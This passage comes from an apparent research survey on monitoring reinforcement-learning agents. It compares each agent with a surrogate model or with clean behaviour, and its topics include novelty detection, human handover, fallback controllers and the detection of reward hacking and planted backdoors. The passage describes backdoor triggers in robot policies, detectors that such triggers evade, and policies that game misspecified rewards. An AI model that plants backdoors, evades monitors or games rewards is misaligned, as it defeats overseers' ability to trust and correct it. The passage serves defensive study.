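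These networks were small and did not choose actions in an environment. The simplified versions were still neural networks, with one part simplified at a time, whereas a distilled tree replaces the whole agent. Despite these differences, a tree seems more likely to have this problem, because it discards far more of what the original uses.

The delivery robot might encounter a closed level-crossing barrier three metres ahead. Its training included no such barriers, but it learned to stop well before parked vehicles that block its way, and it stops here too. The tree outputs "drive on" because nothing is within two metres. The state is novel, and the two disagree because the robot generalises well from its training.

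When the robot and the tree disagree in an unfamiliar state, the robot could often be the one that is right. Suppose each of 100 unfamiliar states has one right action, and the robot takes it in 90 of them and the tree in 60. Both must then be right in at least 50 states. If they are both right in exactly 50, the robot alone is right in 40 and the tree alone in 10, so the robot is right in 80% of the disagreements in which one of them is right. A larger overlap raises that share. This result depends on the robot generalising better than the tree. Friedman and colleagues deliberately chose tests on which one could expect the original model to generalise to some extent, and in an entirely unfamiliar state both may do no better than chance.

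### Measuring novelty directly

An engineer who wants to detect novelty can also measure how far a state is from the recorded ones. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do this with the numbers f(s) in the last hidden layer of the agent's network. For each action c, they calculate the average μ_c of these numbers and their covariance Σ_c, which describes how they vary together. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest average:

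M(s) = min over c of (f(s) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (f(s) − μ_c).

With a single feature, the score is the squared number of standard deviations from the average. Suppose the brightness of the ground ahead of the delivery robot averages 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the trench has a brightness of 0.35. The score is (0.25/0.05)² = 25. If the feature follows a bell curve, 5% of normal states score above 3.84, so the trench stands out clearly. But a harmless strip of black paint would get the same score. The method would also miss the trench if the engineer had only recorded the battery level and the distance to the nearest object.

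Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Atari agents by mixing normal frames with an equal number from a different game, so guessing is 50% accurate. They also tried a robust version that estimates the averages and covariances from the most compact part of the data. The table gives a few of their results.

| Agent's game | Source of the novel frames | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
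| Breakout | Asterix | 50.4% | 90.6% |
| Asterix | Space Invaders | 49.4% | 46.4% |
| Fishing Derby | Tutankham | 50.4% | 62.0% |
| Tutankham | Enduro | 99.1% | 94.9% |

The plain version often failed to separate normal frames from frames of another game, which are about as novel as a state can be. One possible reason is that the distance uses the agent's own features. If the network discards what is unusual about a frame, no distance between those features can recover it. Comparing the agent's actions with a surrogate's has the same problem, because the actions come from the same features and contain even less information.

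The kind of novelty also matters. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a lunar-landing agent with four actions, using nine kinds of fault, such as sensor noise and a stuck engine. The best detector predicted the next state from the current state and action and measured the error. Its average AUC was 0.874, compared with 0.730 for a density estimate, 0.720 for disagreement among several models that each predicted the next state, and 0.649 for the Mahalanobis distance. To catch 95% of the faulty steps, the disagreement detector would also have flagged 64% of the normal ones. This detector compares predictions of the next state, not choices of action, but its result suggests that disagreement between models has no general advantage over simpler measures.

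A delay in the sensor readings was one of the hardest faults to detect, with a best AUC of 0.697. A delayed reading is an ordinary state that arrives late, so it does not look unusual by itself. A tree that gets only the current reading would disagree with the agent about as often as usual, even though the lander is no longer in that state. Detecting the delay requires comparing the reading with earlier ones and with the actions taken in between.

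Mittag and colleagues also found that several detectors, including the one based on disagreement, gave higher scores later in a run even when nothing was wrong. For five of the eight detectors, the AUC for separating late from early steps in fault-free runs was between 0.64 and 0.68. They therefore compared faulty and normal runs at the same time step. The same precaution makes sense with a surrogate, which might disagree with the delivery robot more often near the depot at the end of every trip.

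### Novelty and failure on robot arms

None of these tests shows how well novelty predicts trouble. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) compared RND with other ways of predicting when robots that manipulate objects will fail. They trained RND only on successful runs, so a high score means a run does not resemble a success. Another method, LogpZO, also learns only from successes but estimates directly how unlikely a situation is. Their own monitor, ReAP, learns from both successes and failures and predicts the effect of the robot's next actions.

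The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs that a method flags and the share of successful runs that it does not flag. Random guessing scores 0.5. The first four rows are simulations with different robot policies, and the last three are tests on a real robot with 40 runs each.

| Setting | RND | LogpZO | ReAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 tasks, OpenVLA policy | 0.715 | 0.531 | 0.770 |
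| LIBERO-10 tasks, π₀ policy | 0.874 | 0.862 | 0.865 |
| RoboTwin tasks, π₀.₅ policy | 0.733 | 0.775 | 0.785 |
| RoboTwin tasks, Fast-WAM policy | 0.585 | 0.561 | 0.779 |
| Folding cloth | 0.664 | 0.650 | 0.713 |
| Stacking plates | 0.721 | 0.893 | 0.900 |
| Picking up cubes | 0.695 | 0.632 | 0.800 |

RND did better than LogpZO in five of the seven settings, so a mismatch between two networks can be at least as informative as a direct estimate of novelty. But with the Fast-WAM policy, RND and LogpZO both performed close to chance, while ReAP did not. A robot can fail while doing something that looks familiar, such as closing its gripper slightly too early, or succeed while doing something that looks unusual. ReAP had the advantage of labelled failures, which an engineer checking a new agent may not have.

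Liu and colleagues did not test a readable surrogate. A tree would probably not detect novelty better than RND, given its background disagreements and few possible outputs. RND is also fast enough to run alongside a tree. In Liu and colleagues' timing test, each check took 83 milliseconds, 67 of which the robot's policy needed anyway. With both running, the engineer could see whether a disagreement occurred in a familiar state, where novelty is an unlikely explanation, and might also get a warning about the trench.

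## Judging how much a disagreement matters and who should act

A disagreement in a familiar state usually doesn't matter. In *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of policies to merge a car into another lane, giving both policies in a pair the same reward and amount of training. Both did the task almost perfectly, but over 1,000 runs they chose different actions between 1,843 and 2,910 times.

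A large value gap can overstate how much a disagreement matters, partly because many tasks have several good solutions. Suppose one policy overtakes a slow van on the left and another overtakes it on the right. Each policy may assign a low Q-value to the other's choice, which makes the value gap look large. But if both cars are ahead of the van ten seconds later, in the same lane and at the same speed, the choice made no difference. Comparing where the choices lead helps identify the disagreements that do matter.

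### Following both choices for a few steps

*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) does this with an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS, which compares two policies, the leader and the disagreer, in a simulator.

1. Let the leader act. In each state, compute the action the disagreer would take.
2. When the two actions differ, save the state. Let the disagreer take control for h steps and record the states it reaches.
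3. Go back to the saved state and let the leader continue. Its next h steps are the other branch.
4. Repeat this for several runs, then swap the roles, because the leader determines which states come up.
5. Score each pair of branches and keep the highest-scoring ones, leaving out any that overlap too much.

The two policies may have Q-values on different scales, so the algorithm first rescales each set to run from 0 to 1:

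Q′ = (Q − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min).

A policy's rating of a state is its highest rescaled Q-value there. V(s) is the sum of the two policies' ratings, so it lies between 0 and 2. The importance of a disagreement is

Im = |V(s_L) − V(s_D)|,

where s_L and s_D are the last states of the leader's and the disagreer's branches.

The table works through three invented disagreements between two cars. Each cell gives the leader's rating first and the disagreer's second.

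| Leader's choice / disagreer's choice | Ratings of leader's last state | Ratings of disagreer's last state | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake on the left / on the right | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.79, 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Stay behind the van / pull out in front of a fast car | 0.78, 0.74 | 0.30, 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Keep a long gap / keep a short gap | 0.90, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.90 | 0 |

In the first row, the cars end up in almost the same situation. In the second, the ratings add up to 1.52 for the leader's last state and 0.72 for the disagreer's, and even the disagreer's own Q-values rate its position as bad. The third row shows a weakness of the formula. If one policy was trained with a reward for keeping its distance and the other with a reward for speed, their ratings can cancel out and give a real conflict a score of zero.

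The formula also leaves out what happens before the last state. If one car runs a red light without hitting anything and the other waits, their last states may have similar ratings. An engineer who wants to capture that difference would have to count violations within each branch.

Amitai and Amir tested whether the highest-scoring branches help people compare agents. In the first study, 74 people watched short clips of agents playing Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The agents' average scores were about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. Some participants watched pairs of branches from DISAGREEMENTS, and the others watched clips from an earlier method, HIGHLIGHTS, which picks the states where one agent's best action has a much higher Q-value than its second best. The DISAGREEMENTS group identified the better agent significantly more often in all three comparisons. One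 HIGHLIGHTS clip showed the best agent jumping back and forth between logs, and some participants concluded it was indecisive.

The second study gave weaker results. Forty-five people judged which of two driving agents had more of some trait, such as keeping its distance from other cars. Participants gave significantly more correct answers with DISAGREEMENTS in one of the two comparisons, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips for one agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane. They had no clear preference between the methods, and participants' confidence did not differ significantly between methods in either study. Both studies tested whether people can choose between agents from a few clips, which is easier than finding one dangerous decision.

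### Applying the score to a surrogate

A decision tree has no Q-values, so an engineer comparing it with the delivery robot would have to use the robot's Q-values to rate the last state each one reaches. Amitai and Amir warn that Q-values are an agent's own estimates and may be wrong. If the robot gives the edge of an open trench as high a Q-value as an empty pavement, a path that ends at the edge will look harmless.

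Measuring outcomes in the simulator is safer. The engineer can restore the saved state many times, let each policy continue, and count collisions. In the earlier pedestrian example, driving on causes a collision 5% of the time. If stopping never does, 100 replays of each choice would typically give 5 collisions against 0, which is only borderline evidence of a difference. With 200 replays of each, the typical result would be 10 against 0, which is convincing. The replays must be long enough for the harm to occur, and they can't reveal a danger that the simulator leaves out.

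### Separating mistakes from preferences

Gajcin and colleagues designed a filter for conflicts like the one in the third row, in which two competent policies pursue different things. They collect branches in the same way as Amitai and Amir, with up to ten steps in each, and keep a disagreement if it meets three conditions:

- Both policies strongly prefer their own action. The measure of this is the largest softmax share of each policy's Q-values, averaged over the two policies, and it must exceed 0.8.
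- Their ratings of the disagreement state differ by less than 0.1.
- Each policy's rating of its own last state is within 0.1 of the other's rating of its own last state.

The third row of the table meets the last condition because each policy's result scores 0.90 by that policy's own measure. If one of these scores had been much lower, the more likely explanation would be that that policy is worse at the task.

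The test of the filter compared a cautious policy, trained for the test, that merges behind the other car with policies whose reward gave increasing weight to making progress.

| Weight on progress | All disagreements | Disagreements that passed the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,779 | 182 |
| 3 | 2,464 | 216 |
| 4 | 2,756 | 927 |

The policy with a weight of 1 also merged behind the other car, while the other three merged in front. The total number of disagreements is a poor guide to this difference, since two identically trained policies could disagree 2,910 times. None of those disagreements passed the filter. Gajcin and colleagues also found none that passed when they compared a competent policy with one that had only a tenth of the training, so a filtered count of zero does not mean that both policies are good.

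The first condition depends on the scale of the rewards. Softmax gives each action a share proportional to e^Q. If there are two actions and their Q-values differ by 1, the better one gets 73%. Multiplying all rewards by ten raises its share to more than 99.99%, although the policy makes the same choices. The threshold of 0.8 therefore needs to be reset for each task. The filter also needs Q-values from both sides, so it is better suited to comparing the robot with a trusted policy than with a tree.

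### Do disagreements expose real mistakes?

The most direct evidence comes from a task with known right answers. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) studied recurrent networks that read a string one character at a time, then accept or reject it. Their surrogate was a finite automaton, a diagram with a limited number of states and an arrow out of each state for every character. The L\* algorithm runs the network on selected strings and proposes the smallest automaton that fits the results.

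The next step is to find a string on which the automaton and the network differ. Random sampling rarely finds one if the two are similar. Weiss and colleagues therefore group the network's internal states into clusters, which gives them a second, rougher automaton, and search for strings on which the two automata differ. They run the network on each such string. If the first automaton's output differs from the network's, L\* uses the string to build a better automaton. If the rougher automaton's output differs, they split a cluster and search again.

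One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses, with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The search found seven disagreements between the network and the automaton, each in about eight seconds or less. The network was wrong in three. For example, it accepted "5x.nem", which has no @ sign. In the other four, it correctly rejected a string that the automaton accepted. Random sampling found no new disagreements in 400 seconds.

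43% of the disagreements were real errors by a network that had passed its test perfectly. The surrogate helped reveal these errors even though it was poor. Its last version, an automaton with 134 states, did little better than guessing on the training strings. The automaton's size was also a warning sign, because networks that had properly learned seven simple languages each yielded the correct small automaton in under two seconds. Another network, which checked whether brackets were balanced, had 100% accuracy on about 44,600 training strings. Most of its disagreements with its automaton only showed that the automaton couldn't handle deep nesting, but one was an unbalanced string that the network accepted.

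An agent's reward can substitute for a list of right answers, which is rarely available. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel et al., 2025) presents LEGIBLE, a method that extracts rules from an agent, transforms them, and makes the agent follow the new versions. One Pac-Man agent in the paper had the rule "don't go north if there is a wall to the north and no food there". Rotating it gives the same rule for the other three directions. If the agent scores higher when it has to follow the rotated rules, it had not generalized its correct behavior in one direction to all four.

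The experiments covered agents in six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks. Depending on the task, between 5% and 16% of the transformed rule sets significantly raised the reward. The low end of this range is weak evidence, because with a 5% significance threshold and about 90 rule sets, a few could pass by chance. Randomly generated rules did better than the transformed ones in three of the driving tasks, but worse in the other eight. Combining the best rule sets had a larger effect. In one driving task, doing so raised the average reward from 48.1 to 193.8, while doubling the agent's training raised it only to 74.3.

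Lopez-Miguel and colleagues extended this test to continuous actions with their method ORCAID, whose rules divide the states into regions and give a linear formula for the action in each. They mirror a region by flipping the sign of one or more inputs in its boundary, and use the rule's formula instead of the policy in the mirrored region. One surrogate for a simulated swimmer with two joints had only two regions, one of which covered states where the swimmer is folded up and about to push itself forward. Mirroring the angle of a joint gives the same posture folded the other way. If using the rule there yields more reward than using the policy, the policy has not fully learned that the two postures are equivalent.

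In 61% of the swimmer tests, at least one mirrored rule significantly raised the return, by up to 4.2%. The same was true in 14% of tests on a running robot called Half Cheetah, where ordinary trees did slightly better at 19%. The statistical test accounted for the number of rules tried, so chance alone would produce such a gain in about 5% of tests.

LEGIBLE and ORCAID deliberately create disagreements and then use the reward to judge which side was right. This judgement doesn't rely on the agent's Q-values, although LEGIBLE uses them to extract some of its rules and to block actions. Both methods work only where the symmetry is real. In a country where traffic keeps to the left, mirroring a rule about pulling out could cause a crash. They also miss any behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designers did not intend.

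### Handing control to someone else

During a real trip, nobody can go back to a saved state and try both actions. When an alarm goes off, the system has to let the agent continue, let the surrogate act, hand control to a person, or stop. Researchers in imitation learning have studied the handover in detail, because a robot that learns from an expert needs a way to determine when it requires help.

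Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, introduced a method called SafeDAgger. A neural network learns to drive a simulated car from camera images by copying a reference driver. The two differ in state s by

d(s) = ‖a_network(s) − a_reference(s)‖²,

where the actions are steering angles on a scale from −1 to 1. Consulting the reference driver at every step would be expensive if the driver were a person. Zhang and Cho therefore train a second network to predict the probability p that d(s) is at most 0.0025, which is a steering difference of 0.05. Its loss for each state is

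−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)],

where y is 1 if the difference is small enough and 0 otherwise. When the second network predicts a larger difference, the reference driver takes over.

Even a driving network trained only on recordings completed every lap on three test tracks, with the reference driver in control 7.1% of the time on empty tracks and 10.8% in traffic. Zhang and Cho also trained a version that predicts disagreement one second ahead, which would give a person some time to react.

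This success does not carry over directly to surrogates. The reference driver was a program that knew the car's exact position and the distances to other cars, so it was the better driver when the two differed. A surrogate usually has no such advantage over its agent. But running a small tree takes almost no compute, so an engineer can measure the disagreement directly and needs a predictor only for advance warning.

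Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, argue that the size of a disagreement is a poor measure of risk. A robot arm can move through empty space in many ways, but a small difference can ruin its grip on an object. They replace disagreement with the expert by two separate tests:

- **Novelty.** Train several policies on different samples of the expert's data and measure how much their actions vary in the current state.
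- **Risk.** Estimate the probability of eventually completing the task, with later success counting for less, and subtract it from 1.

The robot asks for help if either number is above its threshold. The user chooses how often the robot may ask, say in 1% of steps, and each threshold is set at the level that only 1% of the robot's earlier states exceeded. The conditions for returning control to the robot are stricter, which prevents control from switching back and forth. The robot's action must be close to the person's, and the risk must be below its median.

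The comparison used a simulated task in which a robot has to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. LazyDAgger is a version of SafeDAgger with longer handovers, and in HG-DAgger a person watches and decides when to step in.

| Method | Successes with help available | Successes alone after training |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 17 of 20 | 24 of 100 |
| LazyDAgger | 11 of 20 | 48 of 100 |
| HG-DAgger | 20 of 20 | 57 of 100 |
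| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 12 of 20 | 49 of 100 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 18 of 20 | 49 of 100 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 20 of 20 | 73 of 100 |

The difference between 20 and 17 successes could easily be chance, unlike the difference between 73 and 24. Both tests seem to contribute. The robot can get stuck with the ring wedged against the cylinder, and it needs help there even though the state may be familiar.

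Hoque and colleagues also had ten people supervise three simulated robots while playing a memory game. With SafeDAgger, the robots interrupted them 22.1 times on average and completed 3.0 tasks. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots interrupted them 7.9 times and completed 9.2 tasks, and people found nearly twice as many matching pairs in the game. When people had to watch all three robots and decide when to step in, the robots completed 5.1 tasks.

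The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that ThriftyDAgger depends on the accuracy of both estimates. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) give a driving example in which variation among policies is misleading. The variation stayed low when the car in front suddenly turned, although a person would have taken over, and it was high on a curve that the agent could handle. Their method, AIM, also learns from disagreement, but with a person whose judgement is worth following. It uses the person's interventions to train a network to output −1 for the person's action and +1 for the agent's action if the two are far apart. It also passes high values back to earlier states so that the agent asks for help in time. They report a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in the human effort required and in learning efficiency.

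*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses task progress instead of disagreement to decide when a robot should ask for help. A general-purpose model estimates from video how much of the task the robot has completed, and the robot asks for help if this estimate drops sharply or stops rising for too long. On four simulated tasks, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık compared the method with five others, including ThriftyDAgger, each over a range of settings. Reward-DAgger reached the highest balanced accuracy on every task, at least 0.96. It also needs no new calibration when the policy changes. But progress usually drops only after something has gone wrong, which is acceptable if the robot drops a cup but too late if it hits a pedestrian.

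### Choosing between stopping, asking and carrying on

The right response to an alarm depends on how likely the alarm is to be real and on the loss from each option. Suppose the delivery robot loses 100 points if it carries on in a dangerous state, 0.1 points if it stops briefly, and 2 points if it waits for a person to look at the camera image. If a share q of alarms is real, carrying on loses 100q points on average. Stopping briefly is therefore better than carrying on if q is above 0.1%, and asking a person is better than carrying on if q is above 2%.

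In the example with 100,000 decisions, plain disagreement had a precision of about 0.2%, which would justify a brief stop but not a call for help. The score threshold raised precision to about 7%, which would justify either. Since stopping is less disruptive, it makes sense to stop first and call someone only if the alarm persists. This gives a pedestrian time to pass, so that help is called only for lasting obstacles such as a trench.

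Stopping is not always safe, though. A robot that stops halfway across a road or on a railway line may be in more danger than if it had kept going, and a drone cannot safely switch off its motors in flight. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists emergency braking, a safe hover and reduced speed among the fallbacks. A person cannot respond instantly, so the robot also needs a safe way to wait for an answer.

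### When falling back on the surrogate is unsafe

Engineers may want to let the surrogate act because it is already running and they can read its rules. This resembles the Simplex architecture, an established design for controllers that nobody can fully verify. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a high-performance controller that normally runs the system, a simple safe controller that stands by, and a monitor that controls when to switch.

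But an ordinary surrogate doesn't meet the requirements for a safe controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* requires a fallback that someone has verified, and this fallback does not have to do the same job as the main controller. A surrogate is built to do what the agent does, and usually nobody has proved that it is safe. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) adds that backup components offer little protection if they share the faults of the original. A tree that learned from the robot's choices may well have copied its mistakes, and in states where it has, there will be no alarm.

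The surrogate's average performance is not much reassurance either, because the surrogate acts only when it disagrees with the agent, which is where it has failed to copy the agent. A tree with 95% fidelity would take control in the other 5% of states. The surrogates that outscored their agents did so on average over whole games, so they were not necessarily right in each disagreement.

Using the tree as a fallback for the delivery robot would be dangerous in several situations described earlier. The robot correctly stops three metres from the closed level-crossing barrier, but the tree would drive on. Tree B would drive on whenever a pedestrian steps out, and the alarm would give it control each time the robot tried to stop. If the tree stays in control for long, its mistakes can also lead the robot into states that the tree's training data never covered.

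Switching control between the agent and the surrogate can itself be dangerous. Suppose the agent would pass a van on the left and the surrogate would pass it on the right. Either choice is fine if the same policy completes the manoeuvre, but if control alternates between them, the car may hit the van. The disagreement is then dangerous only because of the fallback. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore returns control to the main controller only once the system is safe and stable, and ThriftyDAgger's stricter conditions for ending a handover have a similar effect.

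A surrogate can be a reasonable fallback if someone has proved that it is safe in the states where it might take over and in those it could reach afterwards. The verified Pong tree would qualify in its toy game. For most trees, it is better to use disagreement only as an alarm and respond with a separate, simple controller, such as one that slows down and pulls over.

Even with a separate controller, the alarm still depends on the agent. According to *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), runtime checks are appealing because they are separate from the main controller, so engineers can retrain it without repeating the safety argument. A disagreement alarm lacks this advantage. If the robot's maker retrains the agent, the tree still describes the old policy, and the engineer has to refit the tree, set a new threshold and check again which disagreements are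 harmless.

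## Whether disagreement exposes backdoored or misaligned policies

An engineer who receives a retrained robot, or one that another company trained, also has to ask whether its policy is fit to use at all. Disagreement with a surrogate is a poor test of whether training taught the policy to pursue the wrong thing in every state. It is a more promising test for a planted backdoor, where the policy is fine nearly all the time and the engineer has to work out whether a particular decision came from the hidden behaviour.

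### Comparing a suspect with a trusted policy

A policy can earn a high reward in a way its designers did not want, which researchers call reward hacking. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives an example in which a network controlled one of the cars joining a motorway from a ramp. The designers wanted short journeys, but the reward measured average speed. Small networks learned to merge, while larger ones stopped their car on the ramp so that the many cars already on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the people on the ramp were stuck.

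In several tasks this change came suddenly as the networks grew, so tests of smaller networks gave little warning. Pan and colleagues therefore created a benchmark called Polynomaly. A detector gets a trusted policy, which is a fairly small network with acceptable performance, and has to sort other policies into acceptable and problematic ones without access to the true reward. Their own detectors work like this:

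1. Let the suspect act for several runs.
2. At regular intervals, record its action probabilities P and compute the probabilities Q that the trusted policy would give in the same state.
3. Measure the distance between P and Q.
4. Score the suspect by the mean of these distances or by their range, the largest minus the smallest.

One distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q).

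The other measure is the square of the Hellinger distance that XPOMCP uses. If the suspect stops with probability 90% and the trusted policy with probability 10%, and both otherwise drive on, the two measures are 0.37 and 0.40. The table gives the AUC for telling problematic policies from acceptable ones.

| Task and flaw in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Mean JSD | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
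|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.762 |
| Merging, speed measured only near the ramp | 16 (9) | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.571 |
| Merging, speed instead of journey time | 23 (7) | 0.527 | 0.554 | 0.714 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.741 |
| Epidemic rules, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 0.452 | 0.595 | 0.881 |

Every detector performed close to chance on at least one task. The mean distances failed on the example of the car that stops on the ramp. The trusted policy there was a network with only four hidden units, so good larger policies may have differed from it about as much as bad ones did. In the epidemic task, the problematic policies imposed restrictions earlier than necessary. A mean over 200 steps could dilute such a short deviation, which may be why the range did better.

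The samples are also very small. The first task has seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which form 21 pairs, so reversing the order of a single pair changes the AUC by almost 0.05. Pan and colleagues report the best F1 over all thresholds, which is 0.824 for all three detectors in this task. Flagging all ten policies would give the same F1, with a precision of 70% and a recall of 100%.

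### Why a surrogate is a weaker standard

The trusted policy is independent of the suspect policy, while a surrogate learns from the suspect's choices. A tree distilled from the car that stops on the ramp would learn to brake there too, so the two would agree. Raising the tree's fidelity would make it copy this fault more closely. An engineer who read the tree would probably notice the braking rule at once, so the surrogate's rules can still expose a policy that is bad overall, even though its disagreements with the policy can't.

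Comparing an agent with a trusted policy also has drawbacks. The two disagree even when the agent merges better, so somebody has to judge whether the difference is an improvement. For a new kind of robot, there may be no trusted policy to compare with.

### What a trigger should do to a surrogate

As with the yellow sticker, a surrogate fitted only to clean (trigger-free) states should keep outputting the normal action when the trigger appears, while the agent takes the attacker's chosen action. This works only if the trigger barely affects the surrogate's output and the attacker's action differs from the normal one.

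How much disagreement rises when a backdoor is triggered depends on what the attacker wants the agent to do. Suppose the delivery robot normally drives on in 90% of states, and its tree disagrees with it in 5% of states without triggers. If a yellow sticker makes the robot stop, the two will disagree in about 90% of states with a sticker, and the AUC of disagreement as a trigger detector is about 0.925. If the sticker makes the robot keep driving regardless of what is ahead, they will disagree in only about 10% of such states, and the AUC falls to 0.525. Those 10% are the states in which the robot should have stopped, so disagreement reveals the backdoor when it does harm but gives no warning beforehand.

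A literature search found no direct test of whether disagreement with a distilled policy exposes backdoors or misalignment. *BAFFLE* (2022), which describes a way to plant backdoors through training data, recommends explanation methods as a possible defence because unexpected patterns in the explanations could reveal a backdoor. It does not test this defence.

A single decision is hard to judge. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) measured the reward of agents with an active backdoor and found that the failure was hard to recognise at the first step but became clear after about 40 steps. A surrogate could flag the first wrong action before the reward dropped, but at that point the engineer could not easily tell the wrong action from one of the tree's ordinary mismatches.

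### Detectors fitted to clean runs

Several detectors compare an agent with a record of clean behaviour without using a readable surrogate. The simplest is from Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*. From clean runs, they compute the mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ of the probability of each action k. If the agent now gives the actions probabilities pₖ, the drift score is

½ Σ ((pₖ − μₖ)/σₖ)²,

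apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. They average this score over a run, combine the average with the share of steps whose scores would be rare in clean runs, and flag the run if the total exceeds the 95th percentile for clean runs. On four Atari games, the AUC was above 0.90.

The drift score amounts to disagreement with a surrogate that ignores the state and always outputs the average probabilities. Suppose the delivery robot's probability of stopping has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and it otherwise drives on. If the robot stops for a sticker with probability 0.95, the score is (0.85/0.3)² ≈ 8. Stopping for a pedestrian with the same probability gives the same score. A tree would predict the stop for the pedestrian but not the one for the sticker, so a surrogate that takes the state into account should raise fewer false alarms here.

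BehaviorGuard can also intervene after five suspicious steps in a row by replacing about half of the agent's actions with the most common action at that time step in clean runs. In Breakout, this raised the average score with triggers present from 33 to 518, compared with 445 for the undefended policy without triggers. This is surprising because the replacement depends on the time step and not on where the ball is. The method may benefit from games that unfold in much the same way each time. Yu and colleagues expect it to need recalibration when opponents or policies change.

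*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) does take the state into account. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, to 20,000 clean runs. The uncertainty is low for a state-action pair that resembles the clean ones and high for an unusual pair. In the simplest case, with one clean pair z and a similarity k(x, z) between 0 and 1, the uncertainty about a new pair x is 1 − k(x, z)². Because the model needs complete runs, *PolicyGuard* joins the steps so far to the endings of recorded runs and averages the middle half of the resulting uncertainties.

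PolicyGuard's average AUC was 0.856 on three Atari games where the trigger was a small patch of pixels, and 0.859 on four two-player games where it was a sequence of moves by the opponent. Guo and Huang also tested hard-coded backdoors, in which a separate program takes over from a normal policy when it detects the trigger. PolicyGuard averaged 0.868 and 0.878 on these, while four of the five methods they compared it with were close to 0.5.

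With these scores, PolicyGuard would still raise many false alarms. Against one recent attack on Pong, it caught 75.3% of the affected steps and flagged 10.1% of the others. If the trigger is active in one step out of 1,000, only about 0.7% of the flagged steps would be affected ones. It is also unclear whose behaviour the suspect is being compared with. Guo and Huang describe the model as one of the suspect's own normal behaviour, but the policies they tested were not the ones they had used to fit it. If the clean runs came from other policies, the method is closer to comparing the suspect with a trusted policy than with its own surrogate.

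A backdoor trigger can look ordinary. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, trained an agent to cross a grid with a river of lava. Extra lava squares appear at random places, and when they form a cross with the river, the agent walks into the lava. Each square is familiar, and only their arrangement is rare. In Breakout, they found that an existing defence, which filters unusual features out of the image, removed a trigger that was a white square in the corner but not one that looked like a missing brick.

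Their detector therefore uses the agent's internal activity. For each of 64 neurons, they recorded the range of activity in 10,000 clean episodes, leaving out the lowest and highest 2%. The detector flags an episode if too many neurons leave their usual range. It caught 92% of episodes with a trigger and flagged 3% of those without, for an F1 of 0.94. These are best-case results, because Vyas and colleagues used labelled triggers to choose among nine sets of ranges and 80 cut-offs.

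A tree that can test for lava might also catch this backdoor, since it would have learned from clean episodes to walk around the river. But the attack rewarded walking into the lava as if it were the goal, so the agent's Q-values would suggest that the tree's action was the mistake.

### Triggers during unfamiliar tasks

Detectors fitted to clean runs can mistake a new task for an attack. *TMT* (2026) tests this with policies that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. It uses three backdoors:

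- **BadVLA:** a white patch in the image makes the robot fail its task.
- **GoBA:** a particular box on the table makes the robot pursue the attacker's goal. Each movement, such as reaching for an object, looks plausible by itself.
- **DropVLA:** the word "carefully" together with a red dot makes the robot open its gripper.

TMT's detector uses two models trained on runs without triggers. One scores how unusual the network's encoded input is, given the previous input. The other predicts how the internal activity changes from one layer to the next and measures the prediction error. The detector flags a run if either the score or the error exceeds its threshold.

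The comparison includes RND, the novelty detector based on a mismatch between two networks. Here it uses only the robot's physical state, not its choices. The table shows the detectors' AUC when fitted to runs of all the tasks, and when fitted to three of ten tasks and tested on the rest.

| Backdoor | RND, familiar tasks | RND, new tasks | TMT, familiar tasks | TMT, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
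| BadVLA | 0.995 | 0.448 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GoBA | 0.972 | 0.189 | 0.996 | 0.983 |
| DropVLA | 0.907 | 0.592 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

RND worked well on familiar tasks and failed on new ones. With GoBA, RND usually gave triggered runs lower scores than normal runs. A tree fitted to a few tasks would probably fail on new tasks too, because it would disagree with the robot whether or not a trigger was present.

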